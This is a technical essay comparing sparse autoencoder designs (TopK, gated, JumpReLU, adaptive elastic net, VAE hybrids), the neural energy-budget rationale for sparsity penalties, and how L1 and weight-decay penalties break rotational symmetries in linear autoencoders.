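BatchTopK lets the number of active units vary from input to input. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the method as pooling the pre-activations of all B inputs in a batch and keeping the kB largest. If the batch consists of the two inputs above and k = 2, the four largest values are 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.3. The input (3, 1.2, 0.4, 0.1) now has one active unit and the other has three.

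But the code for an input now depends on the other inputs in the batch. To avoid this after training, users replace the selection with a fixed threshold, estimated from the activations that were kept in training batches. This can hurt performance. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) studied transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict the outputs of a model's layers instead of reconstructing their own input. Its version of BatchTopK, which shared one budget across all the layers and all the tokens in a batch, performed worse after the switch to fixed thresholds.

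### Learning when a unit should switch on

Gated SAEs, the design of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, separate the decision to activate a unit from the estimate of its size. In the version that *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes out, each unit first computes t, the dot product of its atom with the input minus the decoder's offset. Two formulas then use t:

gate: π = αt + β

activation: z = ReLU(gt + m) if π > 0, and 0 otherwise

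Here α, β, g and m are learned numbers. The L1 penalty applies to ReLU(π), not z. Suppose t takes the values (3, 1.2, 0.4, 0.1), with α = g = 1, β = −1 and m = 0. The gate values π are then (2, 0.2, −0.6, −0.9), and the code z is (3, 1.2, 0, 0). The penalty applies to the gate values 2 and 0.2, so it can close gates without shrinking the activations that remain.

The on/off decision has no useful gradient, so the main reconstruction loss can't train the gate's parameters. With the L1 penalty alone, every gate would eventually close. Gated SAEs therefore add a second reconstruction, made from the positive gate values with the decoder held fixed, and its error trains gates to open where that improves the reconstruction. This takes extra computation, and λ still needs tuning. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) puts the reported gain over L1 at roughly a factor of two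 in sparsity. It notes that training SAEs on the language model's final output gave a gain of similar size, and that nobody has compared the two methods under matched conditions.

When α is positive, a gate opens once t exceeds −β/α, so a gated unit is a unit with a threshold. JumpReLU SAEs learn that threshold directly. Their loss is the reconstruction error plus λ times the L0. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adopts this loss for the Qwen3 models. Each active unit adds λ to the loss, whether its activation is 1 or 100. With perpendicular atoms and a factor of ½ on the squared error, setting an activation a to zero adds ½a² to the error and removes λ from the penalty, so the best threshold is √(2λ). A λ of 0.5 gives the threshold of 1 in the table.

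Thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change in θ usually switches no unit on or off, so neither the L0 nor the code changes. The usual solution is a straight-through estimator, which replaces the jump at the threshold with a steep ramp of width ε, but only when computing gradients. Only pre-activations inside this narrow ramp can move the threshold. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), which compared several SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B, used a width of 0.001.

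JumpReLU can also be difficult to train to a chosen L0. *Cross-Layer TopK* used a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between the current L0 and the target. Near the target, this penalty almost disappears and the reconstruction loss dominates, so training stalled above the target, at an average of 452 active units per token. The JumpReLU model had 41.2% dead units, compared with about 3% for three TopK variants. Lowering the L0 too quickly left many units dead, so finding a workable λ took repeated runs.

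### Weighted penalties and random codes

The adaptive elastic net SAE, which Chaudhry and colleagues introduced in May 2026, keeps L1 but varies its strength from unit to unit. It minimises

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ Σ wᵢ|zᵢ| + λ₂ Σ zᵢ²

The weight wᵢ depends on a running average of the unit's activation, including zeros. In the version for Llama 3.1 8B, the weight is the square root of the ratio of a reference level to that average, limited to between 0.01 and 10. The reference level is the mean of these averages over the most active 5% of units. A unit at the reference level has a weight of 1, a unit four times as active has a weight of 0.5, and a unit one-hundredth as active has a weight of 10. All the weights start at 1 and begin to adapt only after 4,000 training steps, because otherwise a unit that started poorly could be penalized heavily before it had learned anything.

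The L1 penalty therefore fades for units with high average activation, not for every strong activation. A unit that fires strongly on one input in ten thousand has a low average, so it is penalised at a high rate. Chaudhry et al. prove that shrinkage disappears in an idealised version, but they assume that the penalty on genuine features becomes negligible, which the limited weights don't guarantee. They also attribute the more even use of units to heavier penalties on the busiest ones, but their formula penalises those units at a lower rate.

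The L2 term stabilises the code. With the dictionary and weights fixed, moving the input by a distance r moves the best code by at most r/(2√(2λ₂)), however much the atoms overlap. At the chosen setting of λ₂ = 0.0001, this limit is about 35r, so the guarantee is loose. The method adds under 0.1% to the computation of a TopK SAE. It has several more settings than plain L1, but moving from Pythia 70M to Llama required retuning only λ₁.

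Lu and colleagues started from the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder gives each unit a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The decoder receives a random draw from that normal distribution, and the loss includes a charge for each unit:

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

This is also a KL divergence, but it compares the unit's distribution for one input with a standard normal distribution and does not involve a firing target. A unit that outputs pure noise, with μ = 0 and σ = 1, has a penalty of zero. A unit needs a small σ to carry precise information, and a small σ makes the logarithmic term large. When σ is very small, that term dominates and is about the same for every informative unit, so the total penalty is roughly proportional to the number of informative units.

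An ordinary VAE tends to use the same units for every input, because its decoder has to ignore noisy units and can only do so with weights that are the same for every input. VAEase, the hybrid from Lu and colleagues, multiplies each draw by 1 − σ before decoding, so a unit that is noisy on one input contributes almost nothing there but can still be useful on another. The model learns the noise level that balances the two parts of the loss, so there is no λ to tune.

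Lu et al. proved that, for data on several low-dimensional surfaces, the best possible solution uses as many units on each surface as the surface has dimensions, in the limit of very small decoder noise. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds it. In a test with three four-dimensional subspaces, VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 units, while TopK with k = 4 spread its activity over 10, 10 and 7. On Pythia activations, VAEase had an error of 39.5 with 22.5 active units, TopK had an error of 45.1 with 30, and L1 had an error of 46.2 with 38.2. These counts aren't L0 values, because units were classed as active using a statistical cut-off.

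The result doesn't hold for every combination of VAE and SAE. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added the same kind of KL term to TopK. With σ fixed, this term amounted to an L2 penalty on the activations. With random sampling, the noise disrupted the selection of the top k units and ruined the reconstruction.

### Reconstruction error at equal sparsity

A fair comparison of reconstruction error requires codes that are about equally sparse. Chaudhry et al. compared two methods at nearly equal L0 on two language models. Explained variance is the share of variation in the inputs that the SAE reproduces.

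| Model and layer | Method | L0 | Explained variance | Dead units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, layer 3 | TopK | 32.0 | 76.0% | 13.9% |
| Pythia 70M, layer 3 | Adaptive elastic net | 33.9 | 71.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | TopK | 127.8 | 65.6% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | Adaptive elastic net | 125.8 | 46.9% | 39.3% |

TopK reconstructed inputs better than the elastic net in both models, with a mean squared error of 0.294 against 0.443 on Llama. It also shrank them less: on Pythia, at an L0 of about 128, the absolute values in its reconstructions added up to 95% of those in the inputs, compared with 88% for the elastic net. The elastic net had fewer dead units, but Chaudhry and colleagues ran TopK without the extra loss term that normally revives them.

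Plain L1 also reconstructed worse than TopK in Bal's artificial model. At an L0 of about 4, the squared error was 0.014 for L1 and 0.011 for TopK. The gap was proportionally wider with less sparse codes. An L1 SAE averaging 14.7 active units had an error of 0.0031, while a TopK SAE with 6 had an error of 0.0017.

The newer designs can still be improved. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, replaced the activation function of trained L1, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs with an adjustable curve, which adds only 20 parameters, and trained the SAEs a little further. The error fell at the same L0 for all three.

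Explained variance can also overstate how well an SAE reconstructs its inputs. In some language models, a few enormous values make nearly all the variation lie along a single direction, and an SAE that captures this direction scores well whatever else it misses. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Chaudhry et al. rescaled every input to the same length, which should reduce this problem in their comparison.

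### Lower error without better atoms

Limiting the number of active units instead of penalizing the size of their activations removes most of the shrinkage and gives a lower error at a given L0, but it does not ensure that the atoms point in the right directions. In Bal's artificial model, where the true features are known, a TopK SAE with an L0 of 9 had about a ninth of the error of an L1 SAE with an L0 of 8, but it recovered only 23% of the features that the model represented well, compared with 27% for the L1 SAE. TopK recovered clearly more of these features only at an L0 of about 4, where it found all of them and L1 found 77%.

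A fixed limit on the number of active units can even discard useful information about direction. Take the input (2, 0) and the atoms (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). The first atom reconstructs the input alone with an activation of 2, and the other two reconstruct it together with activations of 1.67 each. TopK with k = 2 does not distinguish between these codes, because both stay within the limit and have zero error. The L1 penalty is lower for the single atom, at 2 instead of 3.33.

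Delisle and Tan found the same ambiguity in GPT-2, where TopK SAEs represented the dominant direction with a different group of atoms in each training run. When they added an L1 penalty to TopK, the share of the 50 most important units that reappeared in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

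## The comparison with the energy cost of nerve activity

Researchers often defend sparsity penalties by comparing them with the energy that nerve cells use. Neurons signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that use energy, and the brain's energy supply is limited. These researchers argue that evolution therefore favours codes that carry more information per unit of energy, and that few neurons are active at once in such codes. They conclude that a training penalty on active units imitates a pressure that shaped the brain.

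The early steps of the comparison are fairly well supported, but the last is weaker because it depends on how energy use grows with activity. L1 is only one of several penalties that could match that growth.

### What a spike costs

A resting neuron maintains a voltage across its membrane by keeping most sodium ions outside. A spike lets some of them in, and pumps must push them back out. The pumps run on ATP, the molecule that supplies energy to most processes in a cell. When the spike reaches a synapse, a contact with another neuron, ions flow into the receiving cell as well, and that cell's pumps have to remove them.

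Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, estimated that in rodents, spikes use 47% of the energy for signalling, the effects on receiving neurons use 34%, and maintaining the resting voltage uses 13%. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, scaled the estimates up to human neurons, which have longer branches and more synapses, and arrived at 2.4 billion ATP molecules per spike. Currents in the receiving neurons used 52% of this, and conduction along the axon, the neuron's output fibre, used 33%.

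Lennie then calculated how many spikes the human cortex has enough energy to produce. The cortex uses about 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP per minute, half of them for pumping ions. Maintaining the resting voltages of neurons and their supporting cells (glia) takes 1.3 × 10²¹ of the 1.7 × 10²¹ molecules used for pumping. The remainder is enough for an average of 0.16 spikes per second in each of 19 billion neurons. If an active neuron fires ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, only one neuron in 312 can be active at once, even if all the others are silent. Lennie estimated that between one in 63 and one in 25 neurons can be active at once in strongly stimulated visual cortex, which uses more energy.

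These figures are sensitive to the inputs, because the energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large estimates. If the pumps used 40% of the cortex's energy instead of 50%, the rate the cortex could sustain would fall to 0.02 spikes per second, and at 60% it would rise to 0.30. When Lennie chose several values that all favored a higher rate, it reached 0.94, enough for about one neuron in 53 to fire strongly at once. The calculation is good evidence that few neurons can fire strongly at once, but weaker evidence that the share is below 1%.

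Later work also found that mammalian spikes use less energy than the early energy budgets assumed. Those budgets relied on measurements from the squid's giant axon, where sodium flows in while potassium is already flowing out. The two currents partly cancel, so a spike takes about four times the minimum amount of sodium. In the main type of mammalian cortical neuron, it takes only 1.24 times the minimum. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) used this ratio to revise the rodent budget in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*. The share of energy use attributed to spikes fell from 47% to 21%, while the share for receptors on receiving neurons rose from 34% to 50%.

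Zhou and Yu (2018), in *Synaptic E-I Balance Underlies Efficient Neural Coding*, reject Lennie's figure of under 1% because it relied on the energy use of spikes in cold-blooded animals. But correcting this alone does not raise the figure much. Conducting a spike through the cell accounts for about 920 million of Lennie's 2.4 billion ATP molecules per spike, and multiplying that 920 million by 1.24/4 saves about 630 million. The same energy would support an average of roughly 0.22 spikes per second per neuron, which still allows under half a percent of neurons to fire at 50 spikes per second.

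Other corrections would instead raise the estimated energy used by a spike's effects on other cells. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* suggests that the early calculations assumed too low a chance that a spike releases transmitter, the chemical that carries the signal across a synapse. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a review from December 2025, adds that they may have underestimated the energy needed to recycle the packets that hold the transmitter.

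### Information per unit of energy

The argument from limited energy must also consider the information that spikes convey, because saving energy alone would favour a brain that never fires. Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, started from Horace Barlow's "economy of impulses", the tendency of successive stages of the nervous system to represent the same thing with less firing. They showed that the codes with the greatest capacity are generally not the best when energy use is taken into account, and that the most efficient firing rate falls as activity requires more energy.

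Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks*, give a simple version for neurons that are either on or off. The information per unit of energy is

H(p) / (1 + rp)

where p is the share of neurons that are active. The numerator, H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), is the most information that each neuron can carry on average. In the denominator, 1 is the cost of an idle neuron and r is the extra cost of an active one. Setting the slope of this ratio to zero gives the best p:

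p = (1 − p)^(1 + r)

| Extra cost of an active neuron (r) | Most efficient share active (p) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 38% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 100 | 3.3% |

When r = 100 and half of the neurons are active, each neuron carries one bit and uses 51 units of energy on average. When 3.3% are active, each neuron carries 0.21 bits and uses 4.3 units on average. The sparse code therefore needs nearly five times as many neurons to carry the same information, but it uses about 40% as much energy.

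Lennie calculated that ten spikes in 200 milliseconds use over 100 times as much energy as maintaining a neuron's resting voltage for that time, and took the optimal share of active neurons to be about 3%. The cortex could sustain this level of activity in only about a tenth of its area at once, so it would have to direct energy to whichever regions a task needs.

Wang and colleagues put r between 1.3 and 2.1 and got an optimum of 30% to 40%. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as active. In their calculation, an active neuron fires three or four spikes per second, compared with 50 in Lennie's. They also left out the currents in receiving neurons and included ten glial cells in each neuron's idle energy use, where Lennie counted about one. Levy and Baxter's principle holds despite these differences, but it does not determine a particular level of sparsity.

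A brain also differs from an autoencoder in how much energy its idle neurons use. Lennie estimates that a silent human neuron uses 860 million ATP molecules per second to maintain its resting voltage. Maintaining resting voltages accounts for 38% of the cortex's energy use, compared with 13% for the ion movements that spikes cause. Other upkeep uses a lot of energy too. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues note in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* (2016) that only about half of the brain's energy use is directly related to information processing. When they blocked other processes one at a time in slices of juvenile rat brain, they found that renewing the cells' internal skeleton and making lipids were major uses of energy.

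A neuron therefore saves only part of its energy by staying silent, and spreading a code over more neurons eventually uses more energy than it saves. An L1 penalty imposes no such limit, because an autoencoder can have thousands of dead units without increasing the penalty.

The brain's total energy use also changes little from moment to moment. According to *The restless brain*, changes in brain activity often add less than 5% to the baseline. Spikes may still use a lot of energy, because ongoing signalling may account for much of that baseline. *The restless brain* cites estimates of 60% to 80%, though it advises caution about them.

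### Evidence from recordings

Low firing rates fit this theory, but neurons could fire rarely for other reasons. A stronger test is whether the cortex adjusts its responses to make them sparser.

In 2000, Vinje and Gallant recorded from the primary visual cortex of awake monkeys viewing natural scenes. Neurons' responses became sparser when the scene extended beyond the small region each neuron responds to directly, which suggested that the surrounding image helps the cortex form a sparse code.

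Berkes, White and Fiser reached the opposite conclusion in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (2009). They reasoned that if the cortex learns to be sparse, responses to natural films should become sparser with visual experience. In ferrets, responses became less sparse as the animals matured. In rats, responses were sparser under anaesthesia than when the animals were awake.

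The two sets of recordings are compatible, since one compares stimuli and the other compares ages and brain states. The ferret result is more relevant to learning, and it counts against the idea that the visual cortex maximises sparseness. It does not rule out that the cortex balances energy use against accuracy and other needs.

Simulations of spiking neurons give this weaker idea some support. Koren and Panzeri (2026), in *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, compared networks optimised for accuracy alone with networks optimised for both accuracy and low energy use. Both tracked their input about equally well. The networks optimised for both had slightly lower firing rates, and the variance of their spike counts was about equal to the mean, as it is in sensory cortex. In the networks optimised for accuracy alone, the variance was about half the mean. Penalising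 energy use therefore improved the match with the brain in a property that the penalty does not directly target.

But the same review reports that neurons in the cortex often vary together from trial to trial in ways that reduce the information they carry as a group, which is hard to explain by information and energy alone. In mice making perceptual decisions, these correlations were stronger when the animals judged correctly. Koren and Panzeri suggest that they help the next group of neurons, which respond best to inputs that arrive together. A code that is good for the whole brain may thus contain redundancy that a code designed only for information per spike would remove.

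### Which penalty matches the cost

Suppose that keeping a neuron alive costs b per second, that each spike costs k, and that neuron i fires at rate zᵢ. The total for n neurons is then

nb + k · Σ zᵢ

For a fixed number of neurons, the first term is constant. The second is an L1 penalty on the firing rates, since rates cannot be negative. Attwell and Laughlin's budget fits this form. It predicts that one extra spike per second in every neuron would raise oxygen use by 145 millilitres per hour for each 100 grams of grey matter. But the proportionality comes largely from the method, which assigns a fixed amount of energy to each spike and multiplies it by the firing rate.

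If this assumption holds, energy use depends on the total number of spikes, not on how many neurons produce them. The following table compares one neuron firing at 10 spikes per second with two firing at 5 each.

| Penalty | One neuron at 10 | Two neurons at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 2 |
| L1 | 10 | 10 |
| Squared L2 | 100 | 50 |

L1 favours the single neuron only if it can convey the input with fewer spikes in total, as in the earlier example, where one atom needed an activation of 2 and a pair needed a total of 3.33. A squared L2 penalty favours spreading activity across several neurons, and would suit neurons in which each additional spike uses more energy than the previous one. The energy budgets contain no evidence of such a rise. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, use the squared L2 penalty in their main model of neural energy use and explain that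 they chose it for mathematical convenience.

L1 has a closer parallel in models of spiking neurons. Koren and Panzeri report that an energy cost adds a constant to a neuron's firing threshold in these models. An L1 penalty has the same effect on a ReLU unit whose atom overlaps with no others, since the unit's best bias is −λ. But biology does not give a value for λ. The budgets estimate how much energy a spike uses, while λ also depends on how much harm a reconstruction error does, and nobody has measured that in the same units.

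Synapses complicate the formula because they make some spikes more expensive than others. Lennie's figure assumes an average of 17,500 synapses per neuron. A spike that reaches more synapses, or stronger ones, costs more. A penalty that reflects this would multiply each neuron's activity by the strength of its outgoing connections:

Σ zᵢ (c + s · Σⱼ |wⱼᵢ|)

Here c is the energy needed to conduct the spike, wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j, and s converts strength into energy. When synapses use most of the energy, c is negligible. The penalty then resembles Anthropic's fix for the scaling loophole, which is to multiply each activation by the length of its atom.

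A penalty on the weights alone, such as the sum of their squares, applies to a connection whether or not any spikes pass through it, so it is a better model of the energy needed to maintain synapses. In *Constrained Hebbian learning supports efficient representational allocation under structural constraints*, Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026) count this maintenance as a substantial part of the brain's energy use. Dorrell and colleagues penalize both squared activity and squared weights. They justify the weight term by the large amount of energy that synaptic transmission uses, although that amount also depends on how often the synapses are used.

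Lörincz, Palotai and Szirtes (2012), in *Efficient Sparse Coding in Early Sensory Processing*, concluded from Lennie's breakdown that a model should limit active synapses as well as active neurons. They split patches of natural images into broad patterns shared by many patches and a remainder of local details, and applied sparse coding only to the remainder. With 16 times as many units as input dimensions, ordinary sparse coding learned many atoms that covered large parts of a patch, despite its penalty on activity. After the split, the atoms were smaller and more localised, so each unit needed fewer connections.

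### Zeros on a computer

For an artificial network, the comparison with energy is usually only an analogy. Inoue and colleagues point out that ordinary processors carry out every operation regardless of a connection's strength, so inactive weights save no energy. Inactive units don't save energy either unless the software or hardware skips them, because multiplying a dictionary atom by zero takes as much computation as multiplying it by three.

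Skipping zeros saves computation mainly in the decoder. An SAE with 512 input dimensions and 4,096 units needs about 2.1 million multiplications each for encoding and decoding. If 128 units are active, a decoder that skips the others needs only 65,536. But the encoder must still compute every pre-activation to determine which units are active, so the total saving is a little under half. Lörincz and colleagues noted the same imbalance in their model, where every unit takes part in encoding but only the active ones in decoding.

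### When two neurons cost less than one

Firing rates can't be negative, so a neuron can't represent −3 directly. It can add a constant to the variable, so that it fires at a moderate rate when the variable is zero, or a second neuron can represent the negative values. The retina often uses a pair of cells, an ON cell that fires more as the light gets brighter and an OFF cell that fires more as it gets darker. Other brain areas represent many variables without such a pair.

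Dorrell and colleagues, whose paper also asks when energy costs make neurons separate the factors behind their inputs, worked out when splitting a variable saves energy. In their model, a group of neurons with non-negative rates z represents one variable I. A weighted sum of the rates plus a constant must reproduce I exactly. Subject to that, the model minimises

average of ‖z‖² + λ‖w‖²

where w lists the readout weights. They proved that the best solution has either one type of response or an ON and an OFF type, with each type rectified in the same way as a ReLU unit.

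Measure I from its lowest value, so that it is never negative. If a single ON neuron fires at rate αI, its readout weight must be 1/α. The total cost is then α² · mean(I²) + λ/α², and the best α brings it down to

2√(λ · mean(I²))

Now let an OFF neuron take over all values below a small number b. The ON neuron has a smaller range to cover, which saves an amount proportional to b · mean(I)/√mean(I²). But the OFF neuron now fires whenever I is zero, which adds an amount proportional to b · √P(I = 0), where P stands for probability. The single neuron is therefore cheaper when

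P(I = 0) > mean(I)² / mean(I²)

With enough neurons, the optimisation problem is convex when written in terms of the similarities between the codes for different inputs, so this test of a small change is enough to determine whether a solution is optimal.

The following examples use a variable with the values 0, 1 and 2. In the split code, the OFF neuron handles values below 1 and the ON neuron handles values above 1.

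| Chances of 0, 1 and 2 | mean(I)² / mean(I²) | Cost of one neuron | Cost of an ON-OFF pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.60 | 2.58√λ | 2.31√λ |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.18 | 1.41√λ | 2.42√λ |

When the three values are equally common, the ON and OFF pair uses about 11% less energy than a single neuron, because neither neuron in the pair has to fire at the high rate a single neuron would need for a value of 2. When the variable is usually zero, the pair uses 71% more energy, because its OFF neuron is active most of the time. If the non-zero values are spread evenly over a range that starts at zero, the pair uses more energy than the single neuron once the variable is zero more than 43% of the time.

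In simulations, Dorrell and colleagues gradually made zero values more common. The OFF neurons covered a shrinking range and disappeared at the predicted point. This agrees with an earlier conjecture that retinal signals are split because they are denser than cortical signals, which are not split. However, the simulations did not test the threshold against recordings from the retina or the cortex.

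The exact threshold also depends on the activity term being squared. If that term is instead proportional to the firing rate, as the energy budgets suggest, and the weight term stays the same, the pair still has the lower total in the first row of the table, but by only about 4%. The single neuron still has the lower total in the second row.

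## Symmetries of the network: when L1 picks out a direction

Whatever its biological justification, a penalty helps people interpret an autoencoder only if it narrows the range of codes that training can produce. A linear autoencoder, which has no ReLU, shows most clearly how much a penalty narrows that range, because one can write down all of its equally good codes.

### Mixing the code freely

Suppose the inputs have a mean of zero, so that the network needs no offsets, and the hidden layer has k units, fewer than the input has dimensions. With encoder W and decoder D, training minimises the average of

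‖x − DWx‖²

Replacing W with GW and D with DG⁻¹, where G is any invertible k-by-k matrix, leaves every reconstruction unchanged because DG⁻¹GW = DW. G can rotate the code, as in the earlier two-unit example, but it can also stretch it or add one unit's activation to another's. For example, suppose the two units of a code hold temperature and rainfall. If G has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the first unit now holds their sum and the second still holds rainfall. The new decoder subtracts rainfall from the sum to recover temperature.

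The data therefore determine only the subspace that the atoms span. As noted earlier, this is the subspace that PCA finds, spanned by the k principal directions.

Not every penalty reduces this freedom. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) considers a penalty on the squared entries of the product DW. This penalty shrinks the outputs but leaves all the mixing in place, because G cancels in the product.

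### Equal penalties on the weights

Weight decay on the encoder and decoder separately does better. The objective becomes

average of ‖x − DWx‖² + λ(‖W‖² + ‖D‖²)

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of W. This penalty applies to the weights, unlike the squared L2 penalty on activations in earlier examples.

A unit whose encoder weights and atom both have length one contributes 1 + 1 = 2 to the sum of squares. If G doubles the unit's activation, the encoder weights double, the atom halves, and the contribution rises to 4 + ¼. Stretching by a factor s gives s² + 1/s², which is smallest at s = 1. Every invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation or reflection. Only the stretch affects the sum of squares, so rotations and reflections remain symmetries.

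Kunin and colleagues proved that W is the transpose of D wherever the gradient is zero, and that the best weights are

W = RSUᵀ and D = USRᵀ

The columns of U are the principal directions, and R is any rotation or reflection. S is diagonal, with entries √(1 − λ/σᵢ²), where σᵢ² is the variance along direction i. R cancels in the product DW and changes neither sum of squares, so the loss is the same for every R.

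S is the distortion that the penalty causes. With λ = 1, a direction with a variance of 4 comes out at 75% of its correct size, and a direction with a variance of 1 or less disappears. This is another form of shrinkage, but it depends on the variance of a whole direction rather than on the activation for a particular input.

The principal directions are still present in the trained network. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, extracts them from D, but each unit on its own represents a mixture of them. Kunin and colleagues came to the problem through a 2018 paper by Plaut, which stated as a theorem that this factorisation recovers the principal directions from a trained linear autoencoder. That should have been impossible without a penalty. Kunin and colleagues found that the code used weight decay, and Plaut retracted the theorem.

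*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) shows that even in linear networks with several hidden layers, L2 penalties on the weights rule out general mixing between neighbouring layers but still allow each hidden layer to rotate.

### Unequal penalties and a slow valley

The rotations survive because all units pay the same rate. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, gave each unit its own:

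average of ‖x − DWx‖² + Σ λᵢ(‖wᵢ‖² + ‖dᵢ‖²)

Here wᵢ is the set of encoder weights of unit i, dᵢ is its atom, and the rates rise from λ₁ to λₖ.

Suppose the data have variances of 4 and 1 along two principal directions, and the rates are 0.1 and 0.5. When each unit has one direction, in that order, the best squared lengths of their weights are 0.975 and 0.5. Turning the code by an angle θ, and turning the decoder back, leaves the reconstruction as it was but changes the penalty to

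0.885 − 0.19 cos 2θ

The penalty is 0.695 for the aligned code, 0.885 at 45 degrees, and 1.075 at 90 degrees, where the two units have swapped directions. The direction with more variance needs larger weights, so the penalty is lower when the unit with the lower rate encodes that direction.

Bao and colleagues applied the same cosine argument to every pair of units. They proved that each unit at the minimum carries exactly one principal direction, in order of variance, with only the signs left free. This holds if the k largest variances all differ and the highest rate is below the smallest of them. They also proved that no local minimum is worse than the global one.

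Training can still take a very long time to get there. Gradient descent quickly finds the right subspace, which puts it in a narrow, nearly circular valley, and then creeps along the floor towards the right angle. The steps have to be small enough for the steep walls, so they make little progress on the almost level floor. The relevant quantity is the condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature at the minimum to the shallowest. Bao and colleagues showed that it is at least

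2(k − 1)(σ₁² − σₖ²) · Σ(σᵢ² − σₖ²) / (σ₁²σₖ²)

with the sum running from i = 2 to k − 1, even for the best choice of rates. If the variances are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, this bound is about 38. If there are 20 units with variances from 20 down to 1, it is over 6,000.

Experiments by Bao and colleagues agreed with this analysis. On handwritten digits with 20 units, equal penalties never aligned the units, while unequal penalties aligned them slowly under ordinary gradient descent with momentum. Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each weight, was faster. But on artificial data with 1,000 dimensions, even Adam failed to reach a fairly loose alignment target within 50,000 passes through the data once the hidden layer was large. This failure barely shows in the loss, because the reconstruction is already good. Adding a small rotation to each training step made alignment much faster, so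 the slowness comes from the weak penalty and not from difficulty in finding the directions.

A nonlinearity in the hidden layer doesn't necessarily remove the rotational symmetry. Refinetti and Goldt (2022), in *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders*, found that narrow networks with sigmoid-like units learned the leading principal directions one after another, but only up to a rotation. These networks, too, needed a modified training step to learn the directions themselves.

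All of these methods fail when two variances are equal. Squared error in a linear network depends only on the variances and correlations of the data, and these are the same for every pair of perpendicular directions in a plane of equal variance. A penalty can distinguish between such pairs only if it depends on some other property of the data.

### L1 and the rotations it removes

An L1 penalty on the activations seems to pick out particular directions, because the only matrices that preserve the L1 norm of every vector are permutations with sign changes, which reorder the entries and flip some of their signs. Johnston's *Isometries of the Vector p-Norms* gives a short proof.

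Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix P preserves the L1 norm of every vector. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have norm 1, so both columns of P have norm 1. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have norm 2, so the sum and the difference of the columns must have norm 2. If both columns had a non-zero entry in the same row, those entries would partly cancel in either the sum or the difference, and that norm would fall below 2. Each row therefore has only one non-zero entry, which must be 1 or −1. The same argument applies to any pair of columns in a larger matrix. Among the Lp norms, only L2 is preserved by every rotation and reflection.

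Training averages the L1 penalty over the codes that the data produce, whereas the theorem is about every vector. The theorem therefore does not prove that L1 leaves only the order and signs of the units open. A rotation by 45 degrees turns (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71) and raises its L1 norm from 1 to 1.41. The same rotation turns (1, 1) into (0, 1.41) and lowers its norm from 2 to 1.41. Whether the average rises or falls depends on how often each kind of code occurs.

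The missing premise is therefore about the data. An ambiguity survives whenever one transformation leaves the reconstruction loss, the penalty and the data distribution unchanged together. The autoencoder described earlier, for pictures that are equally common at every angle, is one example. When it gives each input x the code of a rotated version g⁻¹x and rotates the output back by g, its average error is

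average of ‖x − gDz(g⁻¹x)‖²
= average of ‖g⁻¹x − Dz(g⁻¹x)‖²
= average of ‖x − Dz(x)‖²

The first step works because rotations preserve distances, and the second because g⁻¹x has the same distribution as x. The average penalty also stays the same, because each code occurs as often as before, but for different inputs. This holds for L1, L0, a logarithmic penalty or TopK, with or without a ReLU. It also applies to data arranged evenly around a circle.

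The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because two codes can have the same total loss by coincidence.

### Three pairs of sources

Two sources, s₁ and s₂, are enough to show all three possible outcomes. If each source drives one input, the aligned code is (s₁, s₂) and the correct atoms are perpendicular unit vectors. Any rotation of this code also reconstructs the inputs perfectly. If λ is small, shrinkage makes little difference, and the code with the lowest average L1 norm has the lowest loss.

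Rotating by 45 degrees gives the activations (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and (s₁ + s₂)/√2. Their absolute values add up to

√2 · max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

so the comparison is between this number and |s₁| + |s₂|, averaged over the data.

| Sources | Aligned | Rotated by 30° | Rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source at 1 or −1, the other at 0 | 1 | 1.366 | 1.414 |
| Independent standard Gaussians | 1.596 | 1.596 | 1.596 |
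| Independent uniforms on [−1, 1] | 1 | 0.962 | 0.943 |

When only one source is active at a time, every rotation other than a swap or a sign change raises the penalty, so L1 aligns the units with the sources. L1 can also favor the aligned code when sources are sometimes active together. If each source is independently 1 or −1 with a total probability of p, and otherwise 0, the average penalty is 2p for the aligned code and √2(2p − p²) for the rotated one. The aligned code's average is lower when each source is active less than about 59% of the time.

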